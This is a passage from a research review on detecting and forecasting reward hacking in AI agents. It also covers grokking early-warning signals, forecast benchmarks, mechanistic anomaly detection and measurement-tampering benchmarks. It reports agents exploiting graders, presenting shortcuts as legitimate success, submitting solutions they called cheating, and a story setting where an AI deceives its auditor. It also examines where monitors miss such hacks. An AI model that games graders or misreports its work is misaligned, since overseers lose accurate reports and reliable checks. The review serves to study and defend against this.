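This reconciliation calls for caution. One model learned by imitating exploits and had a hint in every prompt, while the other had to discover the flaws. Following a hint requires less thought about the grader than discovering a flaw does. A search for particular words will also miss reasoning that describes a trick without using those words.

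The complexity of the flaw probably matters too. Four of EleutherAI's flaws, which were mostly harder to exploit, produced no observed hacks until at least checkpoint 25. For these, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.00081 and the measured rate was 0.00099, a far better match than for the full set. Complicated exploits are hard to carry out by accident, so one would expect deliberate reasoning to come before them. But the estimates at the three earlier checkpoints still fluctuated by large factors, so the match may be partly luck.

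### How often agents mention the shortcut

Beigi and colleagues and EleutherAI followed models during training. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, looked for awareness in finished commercial and open agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents had to build predictive models for three kinds of artificial data table. Each table had a planted weakness that let agents score high on the public test set but not on a hidden one, though they could ignore it. Two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking on average.

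Another language model then read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges had classified as hacks:

| What the agent's text showed | Share of hacked runs |
|---|---|
| It named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| It questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| It mentioned only general concerns about overfitting | 33.0% |
| No awareness | 6.8% |
| No usable text | 0.9% |

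The first two rows add up to 59.3%, which is a better measure of awareness than the 92.4% from the first three. The third row covers remarks about overfitting, which are normal in this kind of work and don't show that the agent had noticed the shortcut.

Agents differed more in how they described the shortcut than in whether they noticed it. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a success in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned it in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. A monitor that looks for admissions of cheating would therefore miss nearly all of DeepSeek's hacks, but one that looks for descriptions of the shortcut would find most of them.

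Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that require several steps and tools, found a similar figure. In 72% of hacking episodes, the chain of thought includes an explicit rationale, as quoted in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). According to the same passage, models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving, which fits the first row of the table.

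Instructions can change what agents write without changing whether they hack. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule against relying on leaks and similar shortcuts, the hacking rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points. In matched pairs of runs where the agent hacked both with and without the rule, adding the rule raised the share that questioned the method's validity from 9.7% to 26.5% and lowered the share that presented the shortcut as a success from 55.5% to 36.6%. An increase in expressed doubt could therefore come from a change in the prompt, with no change in the tendency to hack.

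These figures don't show that awareness predicts hacking, because the analysis covers only runs in which the agent hacked. An agent that notices a shortcut and decides to avoid it might write much the same thing. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require the corresponding figures for honest runs. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of awareness in its hacked runs and the lowest rate of hacking, but about half of its runs recorded no experiments, so the comparison means little.

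Knowing that a solution is wrong is also different from knowing whether the grader will accept it. The report on *Tmax* (2026), an agent that works in a computer terminal, describes a code-breaking task in which the agent read the secret key instead of recovering it. In its reasoning, the agent called this cheating and said it needed to be fixed, but it submitted the solution anyway and scored zero. In PRIME's terms, the agent judged correctness well but predicted acceptance badly.

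### Forecasts that use behaviour alone

Questions about the grader are worth asking only if they improve on simpler forecasts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested one that ignores what the model knows. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, with a second language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept empty or stock responses as correct answers. For each of 14 kinds of worthless response, the researchers calculated its *exposure*:

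exposure = N × (how often the model produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

N, the number of responses per training step, was 256. If the model gives a stock response 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, that response's exposure is about 3.1 rewarded responses per step.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the response with the highest exposure was the first to take over. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in 6 of these runs, and the model's habits alone in 2. Exposure also predicted the timing, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The researchers recorded further predictions before training, and these were correct about the first exploit in nine of ten runs.

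This is a stronger test than the one for PRIME, because the predictions came first and the runs had different outcomes. But the researchers had to fine-tune the model to produce the worthless responses more often. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were of these kinds, and without the fine-tuning nothing happened within 300 steps. Exposure is little help in predicting a hack that the model has never produced. Knowledge of the grader might be most useful then, if the model can recognise a hack before writing one.

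The initial hacking rate alone isn't enough for a forecast. In 325 training runs, *SimHack* found that a model with a higher initial rate could take longer to reach 50% hacking. The learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and chance all affected the timing. The paper proposes a small simulator that learns from earlier runs how rewarding one answer changes the model's behaviour on other problems. Fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the simulator predicted the median onset for a larger model under eight new training recipes with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when using five real runs of each recipe.

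PRIME's lead of 40 steps comes from curves averaged over runs with the same training settings. With a higher learning rate, both the score and the hacking might rise sooner, and the lead could shrink. Individual runs could also have leads much longer or shorter than 40 steps.

A model's knowledge of its grader may predict what happens after the first exploit better than exposure measured before training does. Lyu and colleagues found that a second kind of worthless response sometimes replaced the first, even though its initial exposure had been low. Initial exposure doesn't predict these changes. In the PRIME experiment, the model's explanations of a flaw improved before it switched to exploiting that flaw, but the researchers had forced the switch by repairing the other two. Measuring exposure again during training might predict a switch just as well, without asking the model anything.

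## What does grokking show about internal signals that move before accuracy?

In the PRIME experiment, a signal inside the model rose before reward hacking became frequent. Grokking is a cleaner test of such signals because the network generalises abruptly and researchers know exactly what it has to learn. In grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, then suddenly generalises much later.

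The standard task is modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero when a sum reaches some number p, as on a clock. With p = 113, 50 + 80 gives 17. Researchers train a small transformer on some of the possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. The model soon gets every training pair right but does little better than guessing on the others. Thousands of steps later, with training accuracy still at 100%, test accuracy climbs quickly to nearly 100%.

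To predict grokking, an internal signal would have to show that the intended solution is forming while the network still scores badly on the test set. This is the reverse of detecting a shortcut, where the signal would have to show that the solution is bad even though the network scores well. If internal signals can't give a reliable warning on the simple tasks used to study grokking, there is less reason to expect one from them elsewhere.

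### Measuring the rule separately from memory

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does modular addition after grokking. It treats numbers as rotations:

1. For a frequency k, it turns the inputs a and b into the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p.
2. It adds the angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
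3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is correct.

On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this at several *key frequencies* and adds the scores, so the right answer stands out. Removing the key frequencies reduced the trained network's performance to chance, but removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

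Knowing the rule allowed Nanda and colleagues to define two *progress measures*, which track hidden progress while test accuracy still looks flat:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the network's output. It falls as the rule becomes good enough to give the answers without help.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. Memorised answers survive this, so the loss rises only as the network comes to depend on the rule.

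Both changed continuously before grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains why test accuracy lagged behind. The components that carry out the rule form before test accuracy jumps, but noise from the memorised answers obscures their effect until a final *cleanup* phase. *Weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, helps remove the memorised answers.

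Restricted loss is hard to use as a forecast because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, so they could calculate it for earlier checkpoints only after grokking had happened. It may be possible to identify these frequencies earlier. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) compared checkpoints of a network trained on modular addition and found that the six strongest frequencies in its internal codes for the numbers were the same at 13% test accuracy as at 100%. But guessing gives under 1% on this task, so the network had already begun to generalise at 13%.

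How well restricted loss tracks learning also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied it to modular subtraction, where the network also relied on frequencies that didn't count as key ones. Restricted loss was much worse than the network's actual loss, so it would have understated how much the network had learned.

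### Does the order of two training steps matter?

Other methods try to give a warning without knowing the rule. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses the *commutator defect*, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, Xu takes a step on one batch of examples, A, and then a step on another, B. Xu then returns to the starting weights, takes the steps in the opposite order and compares the two end points:

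D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the start, and η is the step size. For example, if a network's only weight ends at 0.10 in one order and 0.12 in the other, and the steps from the starting point have lengths of 0.2 and 0.1, the defect is 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 1. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero, so a large defect indicates that the loss is strongly curved. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

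Xu tested this on two tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of parentheses and outputs the nesting depth at each position, after training on only 50 strings. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of those 12, and the other grokked run gave no alarm. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and Xu reports an earlier alarm for each. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

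These lead times depend heavily on when grokking counts as having happened. Xu's main results require at least 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row. A later analysis in the same paper uses the first time accuracy reaches 95%:

| Task and random seed | Alarm (step) | 98% three times in a row | First reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 2,900 | 600 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 4,400 | 1,400 |
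| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 2,500 |

With the looser criterion, the average lead drops from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. The network already generalised well during much of the longer lead.

The bigger problem is that the alarm comes too early to be of much use in predicting when grokking will happen. On Dyck, it went off at step 200 in all three runs above, though they met the stricter criterion for grokking thousands of steps apart. An alarm set to go off at step 1,000, without measuring anything, would have preceded grokking under that criterion in all 27 runs that grokked, compared with 26 for the alarm based on the defect. Monin compared the image-classifier forecasts with forecasts based only on the step number, and Xu's results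 need the same control.

An alarm that always went off at the same step would also reproduce what Xu calls a scaling law. On SCAN, lead time grew in proportion to the time to grokking raised to the power 1.18, and Xu takes this to mean that the warning is most useful in slow runs. But if an alarm always goes off at step 1,000, its lead is 1,000 steps when grokking comes at step 2,000, and 99,000 steps when grokking comes at step 100,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17.

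The evidence on false alarms is also weaker than it looks. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but by this Xu means that none of them grokked, and doesn't count how many set off the alarm. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a companion paper on modular arithmetic, Xu found that the defect also grew 30- to 50-fold on operations that never grokked, well past the tenfold threshold. The defect was far larger in the runs that grokked, so a higher threshold might separate the two groups, but it would presumably give a later warning. The existing threshold gave a lead of only 600 to 1,600 steps in the runs that grokked.

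Interventions provide better evidence that the signal is related to grokking. Xu suppressed the part of each update that lay outside the directions in which the weights had mostly been moving. This delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task. A push designed to increase the defect moved grokking on Dyck from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, but it had no effect on modular arithmetic and stopped a SCAN model from grokking within its training budget. The suppression results are less specific, since blocking part of every update could slow many kinds of learning.

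### How far apart are the classes?

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at the network's representations instead of its loss. In modular arithmetic, all pairs with the same answer form a class. ILDR, the inter/intra-class distance ratio, compares the spacing of the classes with the spread inside them, using activations from the second-to-last layer:

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own centre)

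If two class centres are 2 apart and the examples lie 1 from their centres, the ratio (ILDR) is 4. If the examples move to 0.5 from their centres, it rises to 16. Golwala calculates the ratio on held-out examples so memorised training examples can't inflate it. The alarm goes off when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

Over eight random seeds of modular multiplication, the ILDR alarm came an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on the size of the weights came after grokking in every run. In single runs on harder tasks, the ILDR alarm's lead was 2,900 steps for modular division and 14,800 for combining permutations of five objects.

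But the 950-step lead is measured to the point of 95% accuracy, so accuracy may already have been rising when the alarm went off. In a separate test of early stopping, Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99% in the five runs, compared with about 1% for guessing. Calculating ILDR requires labelled held-out examples, so anyone who can calculate it can also measure accuracy on them. An alarm set at 5% test accuracy might have done about as well in these runs, but Golwala doesn't make that comparison.

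The method is also limited because the alarm cannot go off before its baseline at step 3,000. When the network trained on 20% of all pairs, grokking came at step 15,800, and the alarm went off 3,400 steps earlier. With 40% of the pairs, grokking came at step 3,000, and the alarm went off 500 steps later. Golwala attributes this to representations and accuracy improving together when data are plentiful. That may be true, but the choice of baseline had already ruled out an early warning in that run.

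Every network in Golwala's main tests eventually groks, so the tests give no false-alarm rate. Experiments in which the alarm triggered a change in training offer a substitute. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth at that point prevented two of three networks from grokking within 20,000 steps, and cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to 16,300 on average. The alarm therefore indicates at most that a network will grok if training continues as before. To show that the timing of the alarm matters, Golwala would have needed to make the same changes at other times too.

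### A plateau with little to see

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) did vary the timing, and also found a task on which the standard progress measures gave almost no warning. In this task, *parity matching*, the network has to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). In one run, it fitted the training data by epoch 375 (each epoch is one training step) but didn't reach 95% test accuracy until about epoch 9,600.

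In a 48 × 48 grid of all 2,304 pairs, the right answers form a checkerboard. Lin and Wang calculated restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard part of the output and the overall average. They didn't need the finished network to do this, so the measure had a better chance of giving early warning here than in modular addition.

In the four runs they examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted at least 5,000 epochs. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, or two readings at their usual interval of 25 epochs. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the checkerboard rose only at around the same time as test performance. The distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early and then barely changed.

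The plateau was not uneventful, though. Lin and Wang found a change in it by disturbing the network with what they call a *weight-decay pulse*:

1. Save the complete state of training at some point on the plateau.
2. Start ten copies from that state, each with weight decay raised or lowered by between 0.05 and 0.25 from its normal value of 5.0.
3. After 500 epochs, return weight decay to normal and continue training.
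4. Record how much earlier or later each copy reaches 90% test accuracy than the undisturbed network.

They repeated this every 25 epochs along the plateau, which took 3,310 copies for a single run. Early pulses changed when the network grokked, but in no consistent order. From around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, larger increases in weight decay made the network grok earlier, and larger decreases made it grok later. This order appeared about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% accuracy, while test accuracy was still at chance.

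Lin and Wang also checked whether the disturbed copies ended up with the same kind of solution. They drew a straight line in weight space between a copy and the undisturbed network, each at the point where it reached 95% accuracy, and measured test loss along the line. After early pulses, the loss often had a large hump, which suggests separate solutions. After later pulses, the hump nearly vanished. By then, a pulse could still change when the network generalised but had little effect on which solution it reached.

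The size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value on the plateau, so it would not have revealed this change. The pulses show that a network can be far along toward the intended solution while several reasonable measurements look flat. Lin and Wang didn't test the commutator defect or ILDR, so it is unknown whether they would also look flat on this task.

However, the pulses come too late to serve as a warning, because checking whether the responses are in order requires training the copies until they generalise, which is the event to be forecast. The method also can't provide a measurement for a network whose copies never generalise. Only 177 of the 1,000 parity networks reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training. Of those, 105 had a long enough plateau and a sharp enough rise, and Lin and Wang used the first 30. They saw the same pattern in 16 unselected networks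 trained on modular addition, so the selection probably didn't create it. But the experiments can't show how often the same change occurs in networks that would never grok.

### When generalisation collapses again

A loss of generalisation is closer to what a shortcut alarm needs to detect. Prakash and Martin (2025) describe such a loss, which they call *anti-grokking*, in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

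They followed it with two measurements that need only the weights. One takes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix of a layer, and fits a power law to the largest:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues of size λ. A small α means a few directions in the layer are very strong. In the theory behind the method, an α of about 2 is ideal, and a lower value indicates overfitting. The other measurement is made after randomly shuffling the entries of W, which destroys any learned structure. If an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix is still far above the range expected for random numbers, some individual weights must be abnormally large. Prakash and Martin call such an eigenvalue a *correlation trap*.

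The 2025 paper describes a fall of α below 2 as an early warning of the collapse. The extended 2026 version, based on the same digit experiment, also calls this an early warning, but it reports in one place that α fell below 2 just *after* the large drop in test accuracy. Its main signal is now the traps, which appear as the collapse begins. Neither paper gives a lead time in steps. The measurements can apparently detect the collapse without test data, which would be useful, but there is no good evidence that they predict it.

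The 2026 paper also found a collapse in modular addition, where α moved in the opposite direction:

| | Before grokking | At peak accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: mean α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: mean α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition: mean traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

On addition, α was almost the same after the collapse as before grokking, so it can't be used to distinguish a network that has lost the rule from one that hasn't learned it yet. The traps can, but they also appeared in a digit network trained with weight decay, whose accuracy fell only slightly and then held steady, so a trap doesn't reliably indicate serious damage. Prakash and Martin also report many layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They suggest that these layers may hurt performance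 unpredictably, but they don't demonstrate any such harm.

A progress measure based on the rule might have missed this collapse. In one addition network whose test accuracy had fallen to 60%, the average output still followed the right six frequencies, and more strongly in absolute terms than at the peak, but the codes for individual numbers had become noisy. Similarly, in the Waterbirds networks, a probe could find the bird even though the answer followed the background.

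### What depends on a known rule

Researchers can use restricted loss to identify the intended solution to modular addition or parity because these tasks can be written as formulas. Nobody has a formula for recognising a waterbird or writing a correct program, so researchers would need a probe or some other proxy for the rule, which could itself pick up a spurious feature.

The commutator defect and ILDR don't require a formula, but they can't be used to identify which solution is forming. If every waterbird in the held-out images is on water, a network that uses only the background will separate the two classes well, and its ILDR will be high. In the grokking experiments, a rise in class separation meant progress towards the rule only because nothing else in the test set predicted the answer.

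Researchers also use that clean test set to measure lead time, which is how long a signal moves before test accuracy rises. On a typical shortcut problem, the test set has the same spurious feature as the training set, so accuracy rises early without a plateau. The move to or from the shortcut would show up only on data without the feature.

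## When do these warnings fail?

Most of the warnings described so far have passed only part of a proper test. Xu did not count how many runs triggered the warning but never grokked, every network in Golwala's main tests grokked, and Beigi and colleagues did not fix their alarm threshold in advance. Howe argues that researchers should score warnings as they would weather forecasts, and built a benchmark for doing so. The benchmark covers only small networks, but several warnings that looked excellent at first failed on it.

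### Scoring a warning as a forecast

Howe's main experiments forecast *induction*, a simple form of copying. If a text contains "Mr Brown" and later "Mr" again, a model that has learned induction predicts "Brown" next. In transformers, this ability depends on a component called the *previous-token head*, which gives each position information about the token before it. The head usually forms before induction, so its strength can serve as a warning.

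Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, and scored the warnings by these rules:

- The event has the same definition in every run. The model's advantage from copying must reach 2 nats, which makes a copied token about seven times as likely, at two evaluations in a row. Howe had earlier used half of each run's own maximum, but one outlier late in training could distort that.
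- A forecaster sees only the record so far and may raise one alarm. An alarm after the event earns no lead time.
- Howe chooses alarm thresholds on training runs alone, so that at most 5% of runs without the event set off the alarm.
- Some runs make the event impossible. Ten had no repeated passages in their training data, so there was nothing to copy, and five had a single layer, which is too few for induction.
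- Howe commits predictions and thresholds to a public code repository before starting the runs that test them.

The blocked runs matter because every alarm in them is false. If a model in an unblocked run hasn't learned to copy by the end of training, an alarm isn't clearly wrong, because the model might have learned to copy a little later.

Howe had planned to compare warnings only by rank correlation, which was 0.977 for both the training loss and the previous-token head. That would have hidden the difference between 50 and 975 steps' notice described earlier. At worst, the loss-based warning came 25 steps late, even though Howe had picked the best threshold with hindsight. The benchmark now requires both the correlation and the lead time.

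The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 in the 30 runs, so a single forecast for all of them would need a 1,750-step window. The forecasts based on the head used a 300-step window, and the ability appeared within that window in all 15 held-out runs.

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Here, too, an alarm was accurate but gave little advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports 24 test runs in which both the alarm and the misbehaviour occurred. The alarm came before the misbehaviour in 4 runs, at the same time in 16 and after it in 4, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. The false-alarm rate was only 2.0% of checkpoints, and all five false alarms came in runs that misbehaved later, so they could also be counted as early warnings.

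### When the training recipe changes

Howe tested forecasts of grokking on 466 training runs before turning to language models. One forecaster combined several signals, including the overall size of the weights. On held-out runs of a digit-recognition task, it gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised. It raised no alarm in runs where the network had learned the wrong structure.

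Howe then applied forecasters fitted to ordinary runs to runs with a changed training recipe, such as one that held the weights at a fixed size. The median notice from weight size alone fell to zero, and the combined forecaster also failed. In the ordinary runs, networks generalised only when their weights fell within a certain size range, so the forecaster had learned to give no warning outside that range. Under the changed recipe, networks could generalise outside it too.

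The forecaster missed real events because of the same information that had prevented false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps' notice, but it tended to raise false alarms when blocked runs resembled successful ones. Monin's forecaster had a similar problem on a new architecture, where its weights and gradients became misleading but confidence and entropy did not.

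Howe partly solved this by combining the probe with a range of weight sizes. The range came from earlier experiments on what makes generalisation possible, rather than being fitted to the training runs. This combination gave 12,400 steps' notice under the changed recipe and missed no events. It works only if someone already understands how weight size affects the outcome, which is unlikely for a new kind of shortcut.

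On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. Some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising, so a warning based on progress could avoid false alarms on the blocked runs only by missing the successful ones.

A measure that needed no labels did very well in validation, giving 34,200 steps' notice. Howe then registered a confirmation test, in which the measure raised false alarms on new blocked runs. It had mostly been detecting changes that Howe had made to the training recipe. This is discouraging for detecting unknown shortcuts, because a detector for those can't rely on labels either.

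Forecasts of exactly when an event will happen also depend on the training recipe. One rule is that copying appears about 975 steps after the alarm. It passed registered tests, with copying appearing within the predicted window in 10 of 10 runs on a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and copying 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

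Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the way to the event, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio:

t_event ≈ 1.19 × t_alarm, with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times t_alarm

The new rule passed a registered test in 5 of 5 runs at another learning rate, but its predictions are much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the old rule predicts copying between steps 6,325 and 6,625, and the new one between steps 6,105 and 7,480. The new window is nearly as wide as the range of event times in the original 30 runs.

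### A warning sign with another cause

In the first artificial language, the previous-token head produced no warnings in the ten runs without repetition. Howe had predicted that the head would form anyway, but the language was so simple that the head was useful only when there was something to copy.

Howe then designed a language in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one, so the head is useful by itself. This time the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Requiring both the head and the first signs of copying to appear at the same evaluation removed all ten false alarms. The combined warning also ranked the ten successful runs perfectly and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

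The same thing could easily happen with reward hacking. A model's activations might represent its tests because it plans to exploit them or because its task is to write tests. Full-text perplexity has already failed this way, rising in models that had no shortcut. Researchers could build blocked runs for shortcuts by removing the leaked answer or repairing the grader while keeping everything else the same. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did something similar when they checked that TRACE scores stayed flat in a model trained without the flaw. A harder test would also include a reason other than a shortcut for the score to rise.

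Howe's combined warning raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but that is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 9%. The main experiments also used two-layer models and tested warnings of new abilities, not of shortcuts. Induction has a well-studied precursor, which a shortcut that nobody has thought of would lack.

Larger public models provide only weak support. In three families of open models, the previous-token head appeared before the ability to copy. But the five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined all gained the ability after about 2.1 billion training tokens, so they can't show whether the head predicts differences between runs. A developer training a frontier model usually has just one run and no blocked version to compare it with.

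### When shortcuts are rare

When shortcuts are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses, 100 of which use a shortcut. A detector that catches 90% of shortcuts flags 90 of them. If it also flags 3% of the other 9,900 responses, that adds 297 false alarms. Only 90 of the 387 alarms, or about 23%, are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of responses that use a shortcut.

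| Shortcuts among 10,000 responses | Shortcuts flagged | Honest responses flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 150 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 270 | 77% |
| 100 | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 10 | 9 | 300 | 3% |

Many published tests resemble the top row, with similar numbers of shortcut and honest cases. A developer who wants an early warning usually has data closer to the bottom row, because shortcuts are rare when a model first learns them. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common shortcuts are.

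Such a detector can still help reviewers decide which responses to check. In the 1% example, reviewing the 387 flagged responses would uncover 90 shortcuts, compared with about four in a random sample of the same size. But the detector would be a poor basis for stopping a training run automatically.

Requiring two detectors to agree can help a great deal if their errors are independent. Two detectors like the one above would then both flag 81 of the 100 shortcuts but only about 9 honest responses, so 90% of the responses flagged by both would be shortcuts. If both raise false alarms on the same responses, the second adds nothing, so whether the signals fail for different reasons matters more than how many there are.

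A signal can also stop tracking the shortcut once developers use it as a training target. For this reason, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates signals used this way from those used in fixed filters or later analysis.

### Flagging unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* starts from examples on which a model works as intended, and flags outputs that the model seems to produce for a different internal reason. It doesn't require a known precursor, as Howe's forecasts do, or examples of hacks, as the activation monitor of Wilhelm and colleagues did.

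The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed this approach in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output may not reveal it.) The cameras can show a diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them. ARC's plan for separating the two has three steps:

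1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own computation, of why it predicts a diamond in those cases.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

Suppose a thief swaps a diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the normal explanation, that light keeps reflecting from the same stable object, no longer holds. For a new input x\*, the aim is to work out how much of f(x\*) − E[f] the normal explanation accounts for, where f(x) is some property of the model's output and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases.

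Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, while ARC's version flags unusual processing. It should flag an ordinary-looking photograph that triggers a different mechanism in the model, but not a strange photograph that the model processes normally.

ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations for real models might be impossible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher describes becoming sceptical of the wider research programme. In a more recent account, an ARC researcher emphasises monitoring training for new structure as it forms, and using that structure to estimate how the model will behave. Meanwhile, experiments on anomaly detection have used simpler statistical substitutes for explanations.

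### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the diamond example into a test. Each case in their four data sets has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In a trusted set of easy cases, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, all the measurements can be positive when the true outcome is negative, which the researchers call a *fake positive*. A detector has to separate fake positives from real ones without access to the true outcomes.

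In the first data set, short Python programs move a "diamond" in and out of a list. The measurements check the list's maximum shine and hardness and whether its printed form contains the word "Diamond". A program can fake all three by removing the diamond, inserting a hard rock and rewriting the other two checks. In the second data set, an AI in a story has to reach a profit target and may plan to deceive its auditor instead. The third uses artificial edits to texts.

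The fourth is closest to ordinary reward hacking. Its measurements are test results, and a fake positive is a wrong program that passes every test. For example, a function that should add x and y can return 2x and still pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The most successful method used disagreement between the measurements. If one measurement detects a diamond and another doesn't, someone has probably tried to tamper and partly failed. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements were positive. They assumed that successful and failed tampering look alike inside a model that has learned to predict the measurements.

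This probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on the diamond programs and 0.86 on the stories. On the edited texts, it beat simple methods but scored well below a probe trained on the true outcomes. On program correctness, no method closed much of the gap to a probe trained on the true outcomes. Simple methods could also rank examples backwards. On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted set alone scored well below 0.5, much like the confidence measures that ranked hacks as less suspicious than honest answers.

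The method worked best on the data set that Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic, and failed on the one they consider closest to a practical problem. One likely reason is that the model was poor at predicting test results, so its activations may have contained little useful information. Another likely reason is that the edited texts and the programs lack strong traces of failed tampering, which the probe needs as examples. A skilled reward hacker might also leave few such traces.

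Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later measured higher scores for the same kind of probe on the two easier data sets, 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect that the improvement comes from small differences in how they trained the underlying model, and warn against comparing the figures directly. If they are right, the earlier scores were partly due to chance. All these scores come from test sets with many fake positives, whereas only 10% of the untrusted cases in the diamond training data were fake.

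### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. A detector that had seen only normal behaviour flagged untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94.

The detector may have only noticed the name, which a search for the word "Bob" could also do. Similarly, a simple string check did as well as the probe for hacked sums. EleutherAI's *mad research update* tested this by using many different names, and detection became harder on some tasks. The best average AUROC was 0.87 for detectors that did not use statistics from the test data and 0.94 for those that did.

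The detector that scored 0.87 used the *Mahalanobis distance*, a common measure of how unusual an activation is. For activations h, it is

d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

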